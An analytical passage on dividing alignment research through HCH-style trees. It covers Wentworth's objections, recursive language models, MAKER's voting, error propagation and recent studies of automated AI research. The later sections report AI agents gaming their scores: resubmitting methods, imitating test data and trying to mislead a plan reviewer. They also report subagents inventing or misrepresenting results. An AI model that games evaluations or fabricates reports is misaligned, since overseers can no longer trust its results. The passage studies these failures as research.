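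The process has to end because the text gets shorter at every level. Its length is the rank that the termination condition requires, so the designer doesn't need to add a counter or have anyone judge which question is easier. The result may still be poor, as the model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books.

This is difficult partly because a detail's importance may only become clear later. If chapter 2 of a detective novel mentions that the gardener has lost a glove, a model that sees only this chapter will probably leave it out, and the model that summarises the ending won't have that detail. Research has the same problem when a laboratory leaves an odd measurement out of its report and another laboratory later needs it.

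Some research has a quantity that shrinks when the work is divided, as the length of a text does. If a proof requires researchers to check 1,000 separate cases, they can divide the cases into smaller batches. They can do the same with a fixed list of models on which they want to test a training method. But the length of an open question doesn't show how hard it is. For example, "Is there a reliable test for deception?" is shorter than many easier questions. A budget also shrinks, but it measures how much effort the designer allows, not how much of the problem remains.

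### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that HCH and similar plans depend on dividing problems in a way that people are bad at. He accepted that some problems divide well. A production line is a good division of a manufacturing problem, and so is a competitive market with many interchangeable products. But a plan to solve alignment this way has to divide the problem, then its parts, then the parts of those parts, and it fails if nobody can divide one necessary part.

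Wentworth relied mainly on ordinary organisations, because they provide far more evidence than new experiments could, at much lower cost. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and didn't try to take credit from each other, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He considered credit assignment, or working out how each contribution affected the result, a major obstacle. If a training method fails after ten worlds have contributed to it, the researchers who combined the reports have to find out whether a theory, a test or some data was wrong before they know which question to ask again.

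One commenter replied that these problems come largely from conflicting interests. Economic theories of inefficiency usually assume that people want different things, whereas copies of one person have the same values. HCH also has a practically unlimited supply of free labour, and the commenter asked why that wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth answered that prices and credit also carry information, which people need even if they agree on the goal. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiating. The housemates had trusted each other's honesty from the start, but they hadn't known how to weigh one person's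 walk against another's. Worlds that share a budget would have the same difficulty, because researchers in one world can't see what the others could do with the days they ask for.

Wentworth also expected some distortions to survive in HCH because its nodes imitate people. People tend to hold back evidence against their own answers, often without meaning to deceive anyone. A report that omits this evidence is more convincing, so it is more likely to reach the top of the tree.

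A third commenter suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's labour on incentives, oversight and training. No company could afford this, but copies are easy to make. Wentworth objected that HCH would have to do this work too, and that it seemed about as hard as alignment itself. This is convincing for a general theory of how to organise research, but less so for routine precautions such as repeating each other's calculations, which researchers can do without solving alignment.

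Others thought Wentworth underestimated organisations. Groups regularly achieve things that no individual could, and new employees can still add something even if each tends to add less than the one before. But a company can choose projects that its staff can divide, whereas the designers of Earth-scale HCH have to work on alignment whether or not it can be divided.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues that dividing a problem makes the search for a solution smaller, because degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. If a solution consists of ten choices with ten options each, there are 10 billion combinations. If researchers can settle each choice separately, they only have to consider 100 options. They lose this advantage if the best option for one choice depends on the other nine.

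Dividing a problem can help even when the final solution can't be divided into parts. Before Scott Garrabrant found logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, he listed smaller properties that such a method should have. He invented systems with individual properties, then systems with several, and eventually one with all of them. The finished method has no separate part for each property. Worlds could work on sub-questions this way, but someone would still have to find the system that satisfies all the requirements at once, and might need to know all the earlier attempts in detail.

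### Why larger nodes help

World-sized nodes need far less division than one-day nodes, which answers part of Wentworth's objection. Suppose a problem takes 100,000 person-years of research. HCH with one day per person has to divide it into at least 36.5 million pieces. Two worlds with 10,000 researchers each could do that much work in five years, and the designer would need only one good division.

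The researchers in each world still have to divide the work among themselves, but they can talk, visit each other's laboratories and change the division when it turns out to be bad. Wentworth's evidence about startups suggests that they will waste a lot of effort, but real scientists have the same problems and still make discoveries.

The remaining difficulty is how to divide questions between worlds. If two questions that should have been studied together are separated, the researchers in both worlds may miss the connection, and exchanging finished reports can come too late. Larger nodes make such mistakes rarer, but each one wastes more work. No experiment has tested nodes of this size, and recent work with language models mostly uses very small ones.

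### Language models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system that divides long texts much as HCH divides questions. The system stores the text outside the model and gives the model only the text's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further calls of a language model. Each call returns an answer, which the code can store and combine with others.

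Zhang and colleagues set a maximum recursion depth. With a maximum of 0, the model can use code but can't call another model. With a maximum of 1, it can call ordinary language models, and with a higher maximum it can call systems that make calls of their own. When a call reaches the maximum depth, the program replaces a request for another recursive system with an ordinary model call. This depth counter guarantees that the nesting ends whether or not the questions get easier.

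The experiments used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per task:

| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| GPT-5, research in 1,000 documents | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
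| GPT-5, comparing all pairs of entries | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |
| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 ($0.82) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 68.7 ($1.10) |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing all pairs of entries | 17.3 ($1.77) | 23.1 ($1.02) | 19.0 ($1.61) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

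Recursion helped GPT-5 most on a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored only 0.1 when it received the whole list at once, so most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model, but each additional level of recursion also helped. The task has only 20 questions, so the exact differences between levels are not very reliable. On questions about code, depth 3 was no better than depth 0.

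Greater depth often made Qwen3-Coder worse. The model frequently made programming errors that led to failed outputs, and Zhang and colleagues explain that recursive calls passed this problem on to the lower levels. They also had to warn the model to keep its calls to a minimum, because without the warning it made thousands of calls for basic tasks. They consider exploding costs an unsolved problem, and note that people typically want to limit the number of rounds at every level. A depth limit doesn't do this, because a single piece of code can make any number of calls.

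How a problem was divided also mattered. In another test, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of long problems with interdependent parts when working alone, 50.6% with one level of recursion, and 65.6% when it also received hints on how to divide them. In mathematics, recursion helped only with the hints. The score fell from 26% to 5.6% with recursion alone, then rose to 32% when the hints were added. The researchers in Earth-scale HCH would have to work out the divisions themselves.

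*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models can learn to work recursively. Each call opens a new context for a subproblem, and the model reads only that context until it returns an answer to the call above. This is even closer to HCH, where a node sees its own question and not the rest of the tree.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used much smaller nodes, each covering a single move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had asked one model to write out the whole solution, and success rates fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

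The MAKER system makes a separate series of calls for each move. Every call receives the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. Ordinary code then passes these positions to the next series of calls. Hubinger's proofs about HCH divide a program in much the same way.

MAKER repeats each call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the winning answer is right with probability

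1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Suppose *p* is 99.9%. Without voting, we would expect about 1,000 errors in the whole puzzle. With *k* = 3, the chance of getting a given move wrong falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of getting every move right is 99.9%. If *p* is 99%, the chance of getting every move right is 34% with *k* = 3 and 99% with *k* = 4. The *k* needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

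The system solved the puzzle without error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, and *k* = 3. This required at least three calls per move, or more than 3 million in total.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

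In a tree of worlds, larger nodes mean the research needs less division, but they are much harder to correct by the same voting method. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each node. At 99.9% accuracy per step, assigning 1,000 steps to a node multiplies the total computation by about 2.7, and assigning 10,000 steps multiplies it by about 22,000. This is because the votes have to match exactly, and two long series of decisions rarely do. Two worlds would never write the same report word for word, so someone would have to judge whether the reports agree.

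MAKER is also given the strategy at the start. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one), and they tested only execution. They report promising early results with a version in which models also propose and vote on ways of dividing a task, but they tried it on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided into such simple steps, or that would take too much computation to divide.

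### How an error spreads through a tree

When voting isn't possible, the researchers who receive a report can check it before using it. Suppose each node makes a mistake of its own with probability *e* and uses the answers to *b* sub-questions. Each of these answers is wrong with probability *q*, and the researchers catch and correct a share *c* of the wrong ones. If any undetected error spoils the result, the chance that their own report is wrong is

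1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − (1 − *c*)*q*)^*b*.

We can apply this to the tree with three levels, ten sub-questions per node and 111 nodes in total. Let every node have a 5% chance of making its own mistake, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong report at each level is then:

| Wrong answers caught | Bottom level | Middle level | Top level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5% | 43% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 26% | 77% |
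| 90% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 99% | 5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

If each node does its own work correctly 95% of the time and nothing is checked, the final report is almost certainly wrong. Checks that catch half the errors still leave it wrong about 75% of the time.

As long as errors are rare, each level multiplies the error rate from the level below by about *b*(1 − *c*), where *b* is the number of sub-questions each node asks and *c* is the fraction of wrong answers the researchers catch. With ten sub-questions, they must catch more than 90% of wrong answers to keep this factor below 1. If they catch 95%, the chance of a wrong report never rises much above 9%, no matter how many levels the tree has. With 100 sub-questions, they must catch more than 99% to keep the factor below 1.

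These figures are too pessimistic for questions where a wrong answer barely affects the final result. They are too optimistic if researchers throughout the tree share a mistaken assumption, because those who check a report will miss the same error as its writers.

So a lot depends on how easy the work is to check. Meyerson and colleagues could compare each move with a known solution, which most research doesn't have.

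### Automated research with a clear score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on alignment research whose results are easy to measure. They chose ten common failures of language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model to behave better. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum.

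A method's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect score. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a goal. These methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

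For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' method was the best of about 150. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

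This is encouraging for automating parts of alignment research, but the humans had already done much of the dividing by choosing the ten failures and the tests for each. The agents only had to raise their scores on those tests. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no test. It would be hard to write a test for whether a theory of trained models' goals is correct.

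When they removed the forum, so that the agents could no longer read each other's results, the best score for flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This suggests that shared memory helps, which would favour strong HCH over the weak version, where the nodes of the tree exchange only questions and answers. But they ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from the best-known earlier work. Predicted worlds with the same textbooks might also send back ten versions of one idea. In this experiment, more varied ideas were not associated with better scores, but the agents could use the scores to choose which version of a common idea to keep. A world working on an open question has no comparable score.

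Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests, and some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. If each of the 111 nodes in a tree cheated independently at this rate, the chance that at least one cheated would be 93%. The agents' cheating shows that a node may tailor its report to pass the reader's check even when the question is harmless, though we can't infer from it how often predicted humans would cheat.

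### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions whose answers have no simple score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls and additional funds for experiments. It could delegate tasks to subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

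The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the days it had left. Other AI systems that reviewed the work pointed out many of the same weaknesses, and the agents mostly responded by making more cautious claims.

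This is much better than agents did on *EXP-Bench* (2025), which has 461 tasks from 51 research papers. Those agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments. Low scores on each step can explain so few completions, because an agent that succeeds at each of four independent steps 30% of the time completes all four only 0.8% of the time. By 2026 the agents could carry out the steps reliably, and judgement had become the main obstacle.

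Both agents also managed their budgets badly. They had planned to explore for about two days, but one settled on a method after five hours, and both ended with more than half their money for model calls unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for the later work. A tree of consultations depends on such decisions at every level, because the researcher at each node has to choose how much to spend on their own work and how much to pass on.

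Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such reports, caught all five. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to show that it catches 90% of errors, since an agent that catches only 55% would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. The agents also had a separate subagent review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. Since both papers were bad, we don't know whether it would have recognised a good one. An external AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

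Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their own team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

We also can't be sure how much any of these experiments shows about simulated researchers. The agents are models that developers trained to complete tasks, and nobody asked them to predict what a particular scientist would write. A faithful prediction of a good scientist would include her judgement about when to abandon an approach and her willingness to spend a month on a better dataset. The failures Kirgis and colleagues observed are therefore not evidence that human research can't be divided.

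They may be evidence about how well these models could predict such a scientist. After an experiment fails, she thinks of something else to try, and a model that predicts her work has to come up with an idea of similar quality. Training for other tasks may have hidden some of this ability, so a model could be better at predicting research than at doing it. To test this, one could give a model real researchers' notes up to the point where an experiment failed, and compare its prediction with what they did next.
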